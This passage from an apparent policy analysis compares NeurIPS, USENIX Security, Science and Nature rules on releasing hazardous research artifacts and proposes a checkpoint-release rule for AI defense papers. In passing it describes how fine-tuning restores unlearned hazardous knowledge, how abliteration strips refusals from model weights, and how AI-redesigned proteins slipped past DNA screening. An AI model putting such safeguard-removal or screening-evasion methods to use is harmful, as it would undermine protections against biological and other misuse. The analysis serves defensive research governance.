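- is guaranteed to operate for many years.

NeurIPS names PhysioNet, an archive of medical data, as a good example. Anyone can get access after learning how to handle data about human subjects and agreeing to the rules.

These conditions fill most of the gap in the main-track rules, which let authors decide who qualifies for a gated model and how long to take over a request. A team cannot admit only its friends if access must be open to a large section of the public, and it cannot stall a critic if it must respond rapidly. The guarantee of many years matters because the student who answers the requests will eventually leave. The procedure must also already be in place, so authors cannot improvise one just before the deadline and would normally have to rely on an institution that runs one.

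NeurIPS says the exception is for unusual cases and warns authors not to use it to limit access for other reasons, for example by putting data behind a data transfer agreement, a contract that the recipient has to sign before getting the data. Misuse is grounds for desk rejection. Authors who want the exception declare it when they submit, and NeurIPS then checks whether the gate is necessary, open and efficient. Reviewers are also supposed to tell the area chair if they can't get in or if the gate seems to break the policy.

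Reviewers may also object that a dataset lacks gated access. The guidelines' examples of papers that need an ethics review include one with a dataset for testing safety guardrails on child safety that does not seem to have appropriate gated access. The track's reviewers can therefore question both too much secrecy and too little, although no rule specifies for ethics reviewers how dangerous a dataset must be before it needs gated access.

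Gating could reveal reviewers' identities to authors who control access. To avoid this, NeurIPS suggests a private link that works without credentials, or a shared login that the authors give to all the reviewers.

Authors may also keep a test set private, usually so that developers cannot train their models on the questions. The paper must describe the private set, but its main contribution must be the part the authors release, which has to meet all the ordinary requirements. The WMDP paper would have complied because its results come from the public questions, but not if its central result had been a model's score on the 122 private ones.

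### What security conferences learned from optional checks

Computer security researchers have argued about artifacts for longer, partly because their artifacts include working attacks. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied papers on machine learning security from the leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Keita and Homan cite its findings that 40% of the papers had artifacts and that the artifacts ran for 44% of those. An outsider could therefore run the artifacts of only about 18% of the papers, or roughly 130. Where volunteer committees evaluated artifacts, authors could choose whether to take part, so the committees could not make them share their artifacts.

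USENIX (2024), the association that runs USENIX Security, introduced an open-science policy for the 2025 symposium. In the first of that year's two submission cycles, authors received decisions on December 11, 2024 and had until January 16 to submit their artifacts. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who don't share their artifacts publicly and permanently risk immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance.

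### The rules for USENIX Security 2026

For 2026, USENIX moved the deadline earlier so that reviewers could use the artifacts. Each paper needed an "Open Science" appendix that listed every artifact necessary to evaluate the contribution and explained how reviewers could get it. Papers without the appendix faced desk rejection. Authors who could not share an artifact had to explain why in the appendix.

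USENIX gave several examples of acceptable reasons across its call for papers and its artifact instructions:

- licensing restrictions or a non-disclosure agreement
- harm to the people studied, as with interview transcripts
- the danger that someone will use an attack before defenses against it are in place, as with zero-day exploits, which exploit flaws that the software's makers have had no time to fix.

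According to USENIX's artifact instructions, authors whose reason for withholding an artifact did not convince the reviewers had to submit it or have their paper rejected. Authors who had to keep one item secret still had to share the rest, so a team with a proprietary dataset still had to publish its code.

After conditional acceptance, an artifact evaluation committee checked that everything the authors had promised was publicly and permanently available, matched what they had given the reviewers, and covered the paper's main contributions. The authors had to use an archive such as Zenodo, because USENIX does not accept GitHub or a personal website as permanent storage. Authors who failed the check or missed the deadline lost their acceptance. According to USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*, authors could opt out by ticking a box to declare that artifact evaluation did not apply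 to their paper, which makes sense for a paper of pure theory.

Comparing the submitted artifact with the published one would have helped in the dispute about which version of SABRE its authors had tested. IEEE S&P, which accepted SABRE, still has no such requirement. In 2026 it only "strongly encouraged" authors to share the artifacts for accepted papers.

For sensitive artifacts, USENIX recommended restricted access on a platform like Zenodo, which stores the file permanently but requires outsiders to request it. Authors who restricted access to a non-sensitive artifact, even after the evaluation, could lose their acceptance. But USENIX did not set conditions like those at NeurIPS on how authors handled requests. Researchers who published a defense could in principle leave a request from a known attacker unanswered for months.

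Checking that an artifact worked was a separate, optional step after the final paper. Authors could apply for one badge showing that the artifact worked and another showing that the committee had reproduced the results. At least two committee members examined each artifact and had about four weeks to discuss it with the authors. Committee members had to keep the artifact confidential and delete it afterward. Authors had to flag any artifact that was destructive by design so that the committee could take precautions.

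### What changed for 2027

In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX only encourages authors to release their artifacts, "to the extent possible while maintaining data confidentiality and industry protections". It still requires them to include the Open Science appendix and explain any omission. The call now lists models among the artifacts, along with code, datasets, benchmarks and scripts, so a checkpoint clearly counts.

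Authors get three days after the paper deadline to upload their artifacts. After that, nobody may update them during the review. For the first cycle, the paper was due on August 25, 2026 and the artifacts on August 28.

USENIX now separates showing an artifact to reviewers from publishing it, which is the most useful change for dangerous material. It accepts that authors can't publish some artifacts because of licensing, "adversarial risk" or harm to study subjects, but asks them to submit these to reviewers if at all possible. Only the reviewers assigned to the paper may see them, and only to evaluate it. Authors who can't share an artifact even with reviewers, for example for legal reasons, have to explain why. Authors must publish everything that can be public before the acceptance becomes final, and the artifact evaluation committee checks this again.

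So researchers with a hazardous unlearned model could let reviewers fine-tune it without releasing it publicly. ICML offers no way to do this.

Other parts of the policy have become weaker or vaguer. The 2027 call omits the earlier statement that reviewers can overrule authors' reasons for withholding something. "Adversarial risk" is much broader than the 2026 wording about attacks that might be used before defenses are in place. The older wording suits an exploit, which becomes less dangerous once the flaw is fixed, but not a model with hidden knowledge of biological weapons, which no update elsewhere would make harmless. The new phrase could cover that model, but it could also cover a defended copy of Llama 3 8B, because its authors could argue that an attacker might remove the defense. USENIX does not ask authors to compare the risk with what is already public.

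USENIX has also stopped taking replication papers. For 2026 it invited studies that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results", which would have included re-tests of defenses. For 2027, a re-test would have to qualify as ordinary research.

USENIX's 2026 rules required papers on machine learning security to include a threat model describing the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. This would help someone checking a paper even without a checkpoint.

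### Badge counts before and after the requirement

*USENIX Security*, a page of statistics on the symposium's artifacts, counts how many received each badge:

| Year | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 107 | 98 | 65 |
| 2023 | 138 | 119 | 96 |
| 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 |
| 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 |
| 2026 (incomplete) | 149 | 51 | 44 |

When sharing became mandatory in 2025, the number of artifacts with an availability badge rose from 142 to 394. The symposium's growth alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase in one year. But before 2025 some authors probably posted their code without applying for a badge, so the increase in sharing may have been smaller.

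The share of available artifacts whose results the committee reproduced fell from 70% to 38%. This drop doesn't show that artifacts got worse, because the table had previously included only authors who volunteered for evaluation, and most of them wanted every badge. The number of reproduced results still rose from 99 to 150, although reproduction remained optional. The requirement seems to have brought in many authors who did the minimum and some who went further.

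These counts leave out accepted papers without a badge, so they don't measure how many authors complied. They also don't include how many teams asked to withhold something or how often reviewers refused. A conference would most want these figures before copying the policy, because if reviewers always grant exceptions, the policy is no stricter than the main-track checklist at NeurIPS.

The 2026 list of papers, secartifacts' *Results*, includes several defenses for machine learning models. Lethe is meant to remove backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) from language models, and Sy-FAR concerns robustness to adversarial examples. Both have only the availability badge. *Fend for Yourself!*, a defense against backdoors in a different kind of network, has all three badges. None of the badges shows whether the artifact contains a trained model, and even the highest means only that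 the committee reproduced the authors' own results.

The highest badge also doesn't guarantee that others can easily build on an artifact, as re-testers have to. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 artifacts with this badge from two other conferences, PETS and ACSAC. ISI, the institute that published the study, summed up the result in the title of its article, *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse*.

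### The two policies side by side

| | NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets, 2026 | USENIX Security, 2026 | USENIX Security, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new dataset, or a reusable program as the main contribution | Any artifact needed to evaluate the contribution | The same, but release is only encouraged |
| Deadline | With the paper; public by the final version | With the paper; public before the final version | Three days after the paper; public on acceptance |
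| Judge | Automated checks, reviewers and area chair | Reviewers for the reason, artifact committee for availability | Artifact committee for availability; no stated judge of the reason |
| Accepted reasons | For a gate: the public good. For missing code: a convincing justification | Licensing, non-disclosure agreements, ethical concerns, attacks not yet defended against | Licensing, adversarial risk, harm to study subjects, legal constraints |
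| Sanction | Desk rejection, or removal after acceptance | Desk rejection without the appendix, otherwise rejection or loss of acceptance | Possible desk rejection for breaking the rules; no final acceptance until whatever can be public is public |

USENIX's rule covers more artifacts, but NeurIPS allows a narrower exception. A NeurIPS author whose main contribution is a dataset can require people to apply for access but cannot withhold it from the public altogether, whereas a USENIX author with an accepted reason can withhold an artifact completely. The NeurIPS conditions are also easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can apply for access and see how long a reply takes, while whether an artifact poses an "adversarial risk" is a matter of opinion.

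### If "dataset" meant "checkpoint"

If NeurIPS replaced "dataset" with "checkpoint" in these rules and applied them to defense papers, it would first have to decide when the rule applies. NeurIPS demands code because reviewers must inspect how something works to evaluate the claims, and that reason applies almost unchanged to a defended model. But methodological papers may omit their code, and most researchers who propose defenses would call their contribution a method, so the same exemption would create a loophole for checkpoints. The rule would have to depend on whether the paper makes a claim about a particular trained model, whatever the researchers call their contribution.

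*Size* would be a minor problem. In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS lists four platforms for datasets with these limits:

| Platform | Limit per dataset | Largest model at 2 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 200 GB | 100 billion parameters |
| OpenML | 200 GB | 100 billion parameters |
| Hugging Face | 300 GB | 150 billion parameters |
| Harvard Dataverse | 1 TB, in files of up to 2.5 GB | 500 billion parameters |

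Llama 3 8B takes up 16 GB, so it would fit on any of them, although on Dataverse the authors would have to split it into seven files. The 64 unlearned models that Che and colleagues released would take up 1,024 GB at the same size, slightly too much for a single Dataverse entry. The three-day grace period at USENIX would also be long enough to upload an ordinary model, since 16 GB takes about 21 minutes at 100 megabits per second.

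Some details would need rewriting. For any dataset over 4 GB, NeurIPS asks for a small sample so that reviewers can judge the quality. A sample of a photograph collection is useful, but a model can't run on a tenth of its weights. A smaller model with the same defense would be easier to handle, but it would be a different model. The automatic checks would also have to do more than confirm that a link works. A program could load the checkpoint, run the paper's main test and compare the score with the reported one. NeurIPS could also record the file's hash at the deadline to detect later changes.

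*Anonymity* depends on which model the authors defended. Anyone can download Llama 3 8B, so a defended copy reveals little about its authors once they remove their names from the settings files and the account. A defended version of a company's unreleased model identifies the company. NeurIPS already allows single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are, for datasets that researchers cannot anonymize, and it could do the same for such a model.

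Protecting reviewers' anonymity is harder when access to the weights is restricted for safety reasons. A shared account hides the reviewers' identities from the authors, but it also hides who downloaded the weights, so a copy that later appeared online could not be traced. The conference could solve this by controlling access itself during the review, since it knows the reviewers' names and can keep them from the authors.

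The comparison with datasets fails on *hazard*. PhysioNet's training teaches well-meaning researchers how to protect patients, and a similar gate on model weights would stop careless users. But someone determined to recover a model's knowledge of biological weapons could take the same course, agree to the same rules and download the weights. They could then fine-tune the model at home, and nobody could take the copy back.

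A stricter access process, with background checks and a committee that reviews each application, would probably violate NeurIPS's conditions that access be rapid and open to a large section of the public. NeurIPS set those conditions to stop authors from using restricted access to avoid scrutiny, and they would serve the same purpose for papers on defenses. But they also rule out the vetting that a truly dangerous model would need.

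This conflict doesn't arise for many defended models, including those unlearned with RMU, because the undefended originals are already public and there is little reason for any gate. An open gate might suit artifacts that fall in between, such as the harmful requests and answers that the circuit breakers team generated for training. Keeping a record of users and having them promise not to repost the files would have some value there.

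The rule on private test sets would transfer more easily. Authors could withhold a hazardous model as long as the paper's main claim was about one they released. The TAR team did roughly this when it released its defended biology model but not the chemistry one. Under such a rule, the team could still have reported the chemistry result, but only as a supplement to the biology result, which others could check.

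The remaining papers are those whose only defended model is too dangerous to be released openly. USENIX's 2027 policy could let reviewers examine the model in confidence, but their access ends with the review, and most of the successful re-tests came from other groups after publication. The alternative is a server that lets registered researchers fine-tune the model but not copy it. Someone would have to pay to run the server for years, while a file in an archive costs the authors almost nothing. The server would also have to return only test scores, because a user who could read the restored model's answers would not need the weights to misuse it.

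## Two journals that published without full release

In October 2025, *Science* published a paper on screening DNA orders, with an outside organization deciding who may see its most sensitive data. This vetting is meant to continue for years and was paid for in advance. In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, an AI model that predicts the shapes of molecules, without the model's code or weights. The journal's editor mentioned biosecurity, while the company that developed the model mentioned commercial interests.

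### A repair to the screening of DNA orders

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies that ship it within days. Before filling an order, a company runs it through screening software that compares it with known sequences from toxins and pathogens. AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its predicted shape, which largely determines what it does, stays much the same. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that the software missed many of these rewritten versions. They then worked with software makers on a fix and tested it.

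The test covered 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the team generated more than 75,000 variants, and the repaired software still missed a small fraction.

The claim about the repair is a defense claim. The class of attacks is versions of these proteins rewritten with the design tools of the time, and the harmful score is the share of dangerous variants that the software lets through. The team worked only on computers, so it had to estimate which variants would still function by predicting their structures, and some of those counted as dangerous may be harmless.

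A later laboratory study used harmless proteins to avoid this problem. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as showing that the design tools may not yet be able to change a protein enough that it evades the repaired software and still works. Like the WMDP questions, the harmless proteins were safe substitutes that let researchers test part of a hazardous claim openly.

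### What the team withheld

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, took an early version of the paper to a workshop in October 2023. The Tech (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised against distributing it. The team kept the work confidential until a fix was ready, as security researchers do with a zero-day flaw. The team told DNA companies worldwide around July 2024 and posted a preprint that December.

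The technical work took much less time than deciding what to publish. In a Microsoft podcast, Bruce Wittmann, the paper's first author, says the first repair took a week or two and the expanded paper about two months. The team then spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what the paper should contain and how to release the rest. No conference could wait that long, although Wittmann hopes later teams can save time by following this team's example.

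The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that others could build defenses, while some wanted almost nothing published. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, explains in the podcast that the team asked what someone could do with each piece of data and whether publishing it would change the risk. They were assessing marginal hazard, the harm a release makes possible beyond what public models and information already allow. The team had generated its variants with open-source tools, so some of the information added little hazard. As a result, the published paper contains much more than the preprint did.

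Jacob Beal, another co-author, reasoned similarly about people. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team decided that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well be told about it.

The team sorted the remaining material into three tiers. Alexanian describes the risk as increasing from one tier to the next.

| Material | How it could help someone who wants to do harm |
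|---|---|
| The rewritten protein sequences | Saves them the work of setting up the open-source tools |
| The sequences with the screening results | Also shows which ones the software missed |
| The code for the whole procedure | Lets them generate and test further variants |

The second tier is also the best evidence about the defense. The paper gives overall results, but a checker needs the result for each sequence to see whether the software fails on a particular kind of protein. Hazardous defense papers will often have this overlap between hazard and evidence, because a list of the attacks that still work helps both checkers and attackers.

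### Who may see the data, and who pays

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, handles the requests. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz explains that applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and that a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. If the committee approves, the applicant signs a usage agreement that requires confidentiality.

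IBBIS assumes that most applicants should get access. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data, and either an affiliation with a recognizable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and invites them to reply if they think it made a mistake.

For a re-test, the usage agreement matters as much as the approval. Horvitz describes the agreements as tailored, so the terms may differ between applicants. Anyone re-testing the software would need permission to publish how many variants it missed and on which kinds of protein, even if the sequences stayed secret. If the agreement restricted those results too, outsiders could check the claim but not report what they found.

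Horvitz writes that "we provided an endowment to IBBIS" to store the material and run the program permanently, but he doesn't give the amount or say exactly who paid. He modeled the endowment on one that supports a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. The arrangement also provides for handing the material to another trusted organization if IBBIS can't continue. Few academic teams could pay for an endowment with each paper, so a conference that copied the arrangement would have to fund a shared endowment.

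The arrangement allows IBBIS to declassify material "when risks subside". Horvitz does not give a date or explain how anyone would measure the risk. Some of the data could probably be released before the rest. Once all DNA companies use the repaired software, a list of variants that only the old version missed will be of little use to an attacker. The variants that the repaired version also missed will remain dangerous until the next update.

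### How independent IBBIS is

Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell DNA or make screening software. These companies could lose business if a checker showed that the repair was weaker than reported, so they would be poor judges of who should see the data. A critic who wants to refute the paper has to apply to IBBIS, which has less to lose but is not a complete outsider. Alexanian, who helped write the paper, works there, and the project's backers funded the endowment.

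Requiring reasons for each refusal makes an unfair one harder to hide, at least from the applicant. Everyone else would learn more from yearly figures on how many people applied, how many got access and how long they waited. A committee member with no connection to the paper could also decide on requests from its critics.

Even a checker with full access might be unable to repeat the test, because the three tiers contain the attacks, the results and the code for generating attacks, but not the screening software. Some of that software comes from companies such as RTX BBN Technologies, which would have to let the checker use it. It is as if IBBIS could provide the attack prompts used on a language model but not the defended model.

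### A second paper in 2026

In July 2026 Wittmann and all eleven coauthors from the *Science* paper, with one new colleague, published a follow-up in *Frontiers in Bioengineering and Biotechnology*. They tested whether the repaired software also recognizes rewritten proteins from shorter pieces of DNA. Two of the four tools did well without any changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. The paper's two-sentence data availability statement describes the supplementary data as a potential information hazard and refers readers to IBBIS.

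So the arrangement was reusable, and a second journal published a paper that relied on it. But the people who used the data had also made it, so this isn't evidence that the arrangement works for critics. The follow-up does show why access matters, because the team built its main test set of 5,505 sequences partly from variants that at least three of the four tools had flagged in the original study. An outsider would need the second tier of data to make the same selection.

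The choice of variants also limits the result. The test excluded variants that most of the tools had missed when whole, so the scores measure how well the software recognizes pieces of proteins that it mostly caught before. The authors excluded those variants deliberately, to see whether cutting up a recognized sequence would hide it. Someone re-testing the software to find its worst case would want to include them.

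The follow-up identifies the tools only as coming from Providers 1 to 4. It warns that the large differences between tools are a risk for DNA companies choosing one, but a company can't tell from the paper which tool did best. There may be a good safety reason for withholding the names, since an attacker who knew which tool was weakest would know which companies to try. Withholding them also spares that tool's makers some embarrassment, and a reader can't tell how much each consideration counted.

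James Diggans, a co-author who works for the DNA company Twist Bioscience, says in the Microsoft podcast that the study's design tools were already two years old when the paper came out. He would like to see the study repeated about every six months. Alexanian says IBBIS was discussing similar arrangements with other groups that had hazardous data from AI and biology.

### AlphaFold 3 without its code

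AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and possible drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off that uses it to look for new drugs. *Nature* published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* on May 8, 2024. The dispute over the paper shows how a leading journal handled an exception to its rules on code, although the paper makes ordinary performance claims rather than claims about a defense.

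*Nature*'s policy required authors to make their code and data promptly available to readers without undue conditions. Magdalena Skipper, the editor in chief, described the policy more loosely in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said it aims to make data, materials and code available on reasonable request, and that the journal accepts they may not be openly available in some circumstances.

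AlphaFold 3's training data came from public sources. The paper included the model's predictions for one important test on drug-like molecules, so readers could rescore them. But readers could not run the model themselves because they had neither the code nor the weights. They got pseudocode and a website that gave non-commercial users up to ten predictions a day and accepted only certain small molecules.

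Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, repeatedly asked for the code but did not get it. He and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in a letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They argue that the journal failed to enforce its written policies on giving code to reviewers and readers. They estimate that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and doubt that anyone could then fully confirm that it matched the original. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

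The daily limit of ten predictions slowed checking but did not prevent it. The paper's antibody test used 71 complexes, which one user could have run once each in eight days. Arne Elofsson used AlphaFold 3 in CASP16, a contest to predict structures that competitors haven't seen. Elofsson notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that only the website was available during the contest. The restriction on molecules was more serious. Wankowicz and colleagues point out that one of the paper's central claims concerned new drug-like molecules, which the website did not accept. Users therefore could not test that claim however many permitted queries they ran, just as they cannot test whether a model resists fine-tuning by prompting it.

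### The release six months later

DeepMind soon promised an open version within six months. On November 11, 2024, it released the inference code, which runs a trained model. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* on November 27, added a link to that code. It does not mention training code or the model's weights.

According to Nature's *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, anyone could download AlphaFold3's code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, and only by request. Tom (2024) wrote on a University of California, San Francisco mailing list that applicants had to submit a form and wait two to three days for approval. DeepMind owned the model and decided who could get the weights, an obvious conflict of interest if an applicant wanted to show that the model was worse than claimed.

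One set of weights would not be enough to check every result in the paper. For the test on drug-like molecules, the researchers used a separate model trained on older data, so the answers could not have been in its training set. They also fine-tuned another version that was given information about where a molecule attaches to the protein. A journal that requires weights would need to specify which ones, preferably by listing the checkpoint behind each main result.

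### Hazard reasons and commercial reasons

Skipper told Retraction Watch that *Nature* considers many factors when it decides on access to code, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing the journal's general approach and did not identify a particular danger from AlphaFold 3. DeepMind said the website balanced researchers' access against protecting commercial interests. ASBMB's opinion essay *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out this difference between the editor's reason and the company's.

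The restrictions fit the commercial reason better. A limit of ten predictions a day would seriously hinder a rival company that wants to test thousands of possible drugs, but it would be a much smaller obstacle for someone interested in a single dangerous protein. A license that forbids commercial use matters to a drug company, but someone planning a crime would ignore it. Limiting the weights to academics could serve either purpose.

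The November release also suggests that biosecurity was not the main obstacle in May. If it had been, *Nature* or DeepMind would probably have explained why the danger had decreased or how the new conditions controlled it, and the addendum does neither. People at the journal may still have worried about misuse, and DeepMind may have assessed the risk privately, but outsiders had no stated hazard to compare with what the release allowed.

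A company may have good reasons to protect a product, and some scientists would rather read about a secret model than not hear of it at all. Wankowicz and colleagues accept that companies have the right to profit from their work, but they object to publishing it as a scientific paper when nobody can reproduce the results. They suggest that a company website would have been the right place for it. The ASBMB essay proposes posting a preprint until everything needed to reproduce the work is available. Either option would have let DeepMind announce its results without *Nature* making an exception.

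The *Science* paper had a much more specific safety reason for withholding data. DNA companies were using software that missed some variants, and the data would help someone find more of them. The researchers also published whatever they thought added no significant risk.

### Who decided, and for how long

In both cases, the authors proposed what to withhold and the editors accepted it. Someone else then took over the decisions on access, but only at *Science*.

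| | *Science*, 2025 | *Nature*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who allowed the exception | The editors | The editors |
| Stated evidence of hazard | A demonstrated weakness and a risk assessment for each kind of data | Biosecurity as a general factor |
| Who grants access | A committee at IBBIS | DeepMind |
| Independence from the authors | Partial, because an IBBIS employee is a co-author and the project funded the program | None |
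| Reviewers | Asked for withheld details, which led to the access program | One asked repeatedly for the code and did not get it |
| End date | None, but material can be declassified | None at first, then a promise of release within half a year |

Reviewers seem to have had more influence at *Science* than at *Nature*, where they had pseudocode and Dunbrack's requests for more did not prevent publication. The *Science* authors had originally withheld more and given their reasons. After the reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details, the authors proposed the access program and developed it with IBBIS, and the editors accepted it. In his account, Horvitz does not say whether the reviewers saw the material before the paper was accepted. An access program for readers is a poor substitute for letting reviewers see it, because the program starts after the journal has endorsed the claim.

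The editors of both journals also had an interest in the outcome. AlphaFold 3 and the first AI "zero-day" in biology were both bound to attract attention, and an editor who insists on full release may lose such a paper to a competitor. This is a reason to have someone outside the journal assess the claimed hazard before acceptance. Neither journal is known to have done so. The *Science* authors did consult outside experts, but they chose the experts and weighed the conflicting advice themselves.

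The promise of an open AlphaFold 3 was easier to check than the *Science* arrangement, because anyone could tell in November whether DeepMind had kept it. A fixed release date suits material withheld for commercial reasons, since a company mainly needs a head start. It suits hazardous data less well, because the danger may last for more or less time than expected. A fixed date for reviewing the exception would work better for such data. Someone other than the authors would then compare the withheld material with what had since become public, and the authors would have to justify keeping back anything that no longer added much risk.

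## A checkpoint requirement with hazard exceptions, tried on five submissions

The editors of *Science* and *Nature* could negotiate over one unusual paper at a time. NeurIPS receives too many papers for that, so it would need a written rule that reviewers and chairs can apply consistently to every defense paper. Two position papers from 2026 propose ways for conferences to verify experimental results, but neither would require authors to release a checkpoint.

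### Two proposals for verifying results

Hicsonmez and colleagues call the release of code, data and trained models the most reliable way to let others validate a result. They don't propose requiring it, because they think the community is not ready. Their survey of published papers suggests that a requirement would be a large change. At NeurIPS, the share of accepted papers with downloadable model weights rose from 14% in 2021 to 21% in 2024, then fell to 17% in 2025. At ICML it was 16% in both 2024 and 2025. These figures cover all subjects, including theory, so the share among defense papers could be quite different. Part of the fall at NeurIPS may also not be real, because the survey program failed to download 41% of the apparent code links in the 2025 papers, up from 25% a year earlier. Some of those authors may not have posted their work yet.

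Instead of requiring a release, they would have authors submit the logs of their main experiments with each paper, along with the saved outputs and a script that calculates the reported scores. Reviewers compare the logs with the paper, and at least one of them reruns the script. The conference then publishes a rating next to the paper, such as "consistent", "inconclusive" or "inconsistent". After acceptance, a reviewer checks that any promised link leads to actual software by the time the conference opens.

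Reviewers would look for bad practices in a defense paper's logs, which could show, for example, that the authors had trained several models and reported the best one. But both checks cover only the attacks the authors ran, and the authors could forge the output files. Under the proposal, the program chairs would post these files, which could also do harm because the outputs of a jailbreak test include any dangerous answers the attacks obtained.

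Authors could leave out the material if they gave a reason, which reviewers and area chairs would assess. Hicsonmez and colleagues would accept private data or very large files as reasons, but not copyright, since reviewers already promise confidentiality. They do not discuss how to judge a claim that the material is dangerous.

Keita and Homan want conferences to require a signed record of each experiment. Authors run their code through a small observer program, which records the code, the printed results and the hardware activity. The observer hashes this record and sends the hash to an independent service, which signs it with a key the authors never hold. If the authors later change a number, the signature no longer matches. The record also counts every run started under the observer, including failed ones, which would make it harder to run an attack with ten seeds and report only one.

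They acknowledge that authors can do extra runs outside the observer or tamper with the operating system underneath it, and that a badly designed experiment still gets a valid signature. SABRE's faulty evaluation would have passed. They propose starting with voluntary records and estimate that making them mandatory would take three to eight years.

A published record from their tool leaves out 50 data files but includes the files' hashes. Authors could record a hazardous checkpoint they withhold in the same way, so that a later tester could confirm that a file was the one used in the paper.

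A limited search found no published call for conferences to require checkpoints for defense claims, though one may well exist. Several papers come close. The 2018 re-test of image defenses and Nasr and colleagues both ask for access to defenses, but as good practice for authors. *SoK* (2025), a study of defenses against backdoors, recommends that every published defense come with source code. It also reports that an adaptive attacker was considered for only about 58% of the defenses it examined.

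### A possible rule

No conference has adopted the following rule. It is a new construction, assembled from the practices and failures in the earlier cases.

1. *Trigger.* The rule applies if a paper claims that a particular trained model withstands attacks or lacks certain knowledge, whatever the authors call their contribution. They have to state the class of attacks and the budget.
2. *Default.* Authors submit the checkpoint behind each main defense result with the paper, together with the code for their attacks. The conference records the hash of each file. Authors make the files public by the deadline for the final version, or they lose the acceptance.
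3. *Access.* Authors who get an exception offer the most open arrangement that controls the hazard. It has to let a checker do everything that the attacker in the claim can do.
4. *Evidence.* Authors who want an exception name the most capable comparable public model and show what an attacker could do with theirs that the public one does not allow.
5. *Judge.* A small panel appointed by the program chairs decides whether the hazard justifies the exception and publishes its reasons with the paper. The reviewers still decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
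6. *End date.* The exception lapses after a year unless the authors show that the hazard remains.
7. *Wording.* If nobody outside the team has been able to test the model, the abstract may report only which attacks the authors tried and how those turned out.

A paper's claims trigger the requirement, which closes the loophole for methods papers. Authors must also state a budget, so they can't escape the rule by making a vague claim. If they promise safety "even against powerful attacks", they would have to say which attacks.

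There are four grades of access:

| Grade | Who can test the model | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The default |
| Gated | Registered users who agree not to repost it, under conditions like those for NeurIPS datasets | Material that careless users could spread |
| Reviewers only | The assigned reviewers, until the decision | Legal obstacles to publication, with little hazard |
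| Outside tester | An organization with no stake in the result, or researchers using its server | Serious hazard |

The reviewers-only grade is unsuitable for a really dangerous model, because each reviewer would have a copy on a computer the conference does not control. It also leaves later researchers with nothing to attack. The narrower wording should therefore apply to these papers too, with a note on what the reviewers tried.

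If the claim covers only prompts sent to a hosted model, query access satisfies the third point, because the attacker in the claim has no other access. The host would have to keep the tested version available and let researchers publish successful attacks.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) answers the checklist question on safeguards with "N/A" because it released no models or datasets. That answer is correct under the current rules, and no further explanation is required. Under the wording rule, authors who withheld a defended model would have to justify withholding it and accept a weaker abstract. The invented team with the unlearned biology model could write only: "None of our six fine-tuning attacks raised the score above 33%. No outside group has tested the model."

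NeurIPS lets authors edit the title and abstract of an accepted paper if the new version does not differ substantially from the submission. A conference that adopted the wording rule should state that narrowing a defense claim is always allowed.

### The marginal-hazard test

The panel's main question is how much a release adds to what attackers already have. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged in this way, against existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. For a checkpoint, the comparison can be written as

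marginal hazard = h(new model) − h(best public model),

where h is the highest hazardous score that an attacker with a given budget can reach when starting from that model. If the result is negative, the marginal hazard is zero, because the attacker would use the public model instead.

Suppose a public model scores 70% on questions about dangerous biology, and researchers train a copy down to 26%. An attacker who completely undoes the unlearning brings the copy back to about 70%, but could have downloaded the original model instead. Similarly, in tests by Che and colleagues, tampering brought none of the best unlearned models above the level the original reached under attack.

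The result of the test is similar for refusals. An attacker can remove them with a weight edit called abliteration, which finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing and deletes it from the weights. Russinovich (2026) reports in *Fool's Gold* that this takes minutes on consumer hardware, and that edited versions of essentially every popular release appear online within days. Somebody who breaks a refusal defense on such a model adds one more unrestricted copy to those already online.

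Checkers could test Russinovich's own defense on a harmless release, even though it is meant for more dangerous models. He trains a model so that, once an attacker has removed its refusals, it gives fluent answers, many of which contain a critical mistake. The defense is only useful if the undefended original was never public, because otherwise an attacker can use the original. He ran his experiments on public models as stand-ins. Because their originals are already available, releasing the defended versions would protect nobody but would also add hardly any hazard, and checkers could attack them freely to find out whether the method works.

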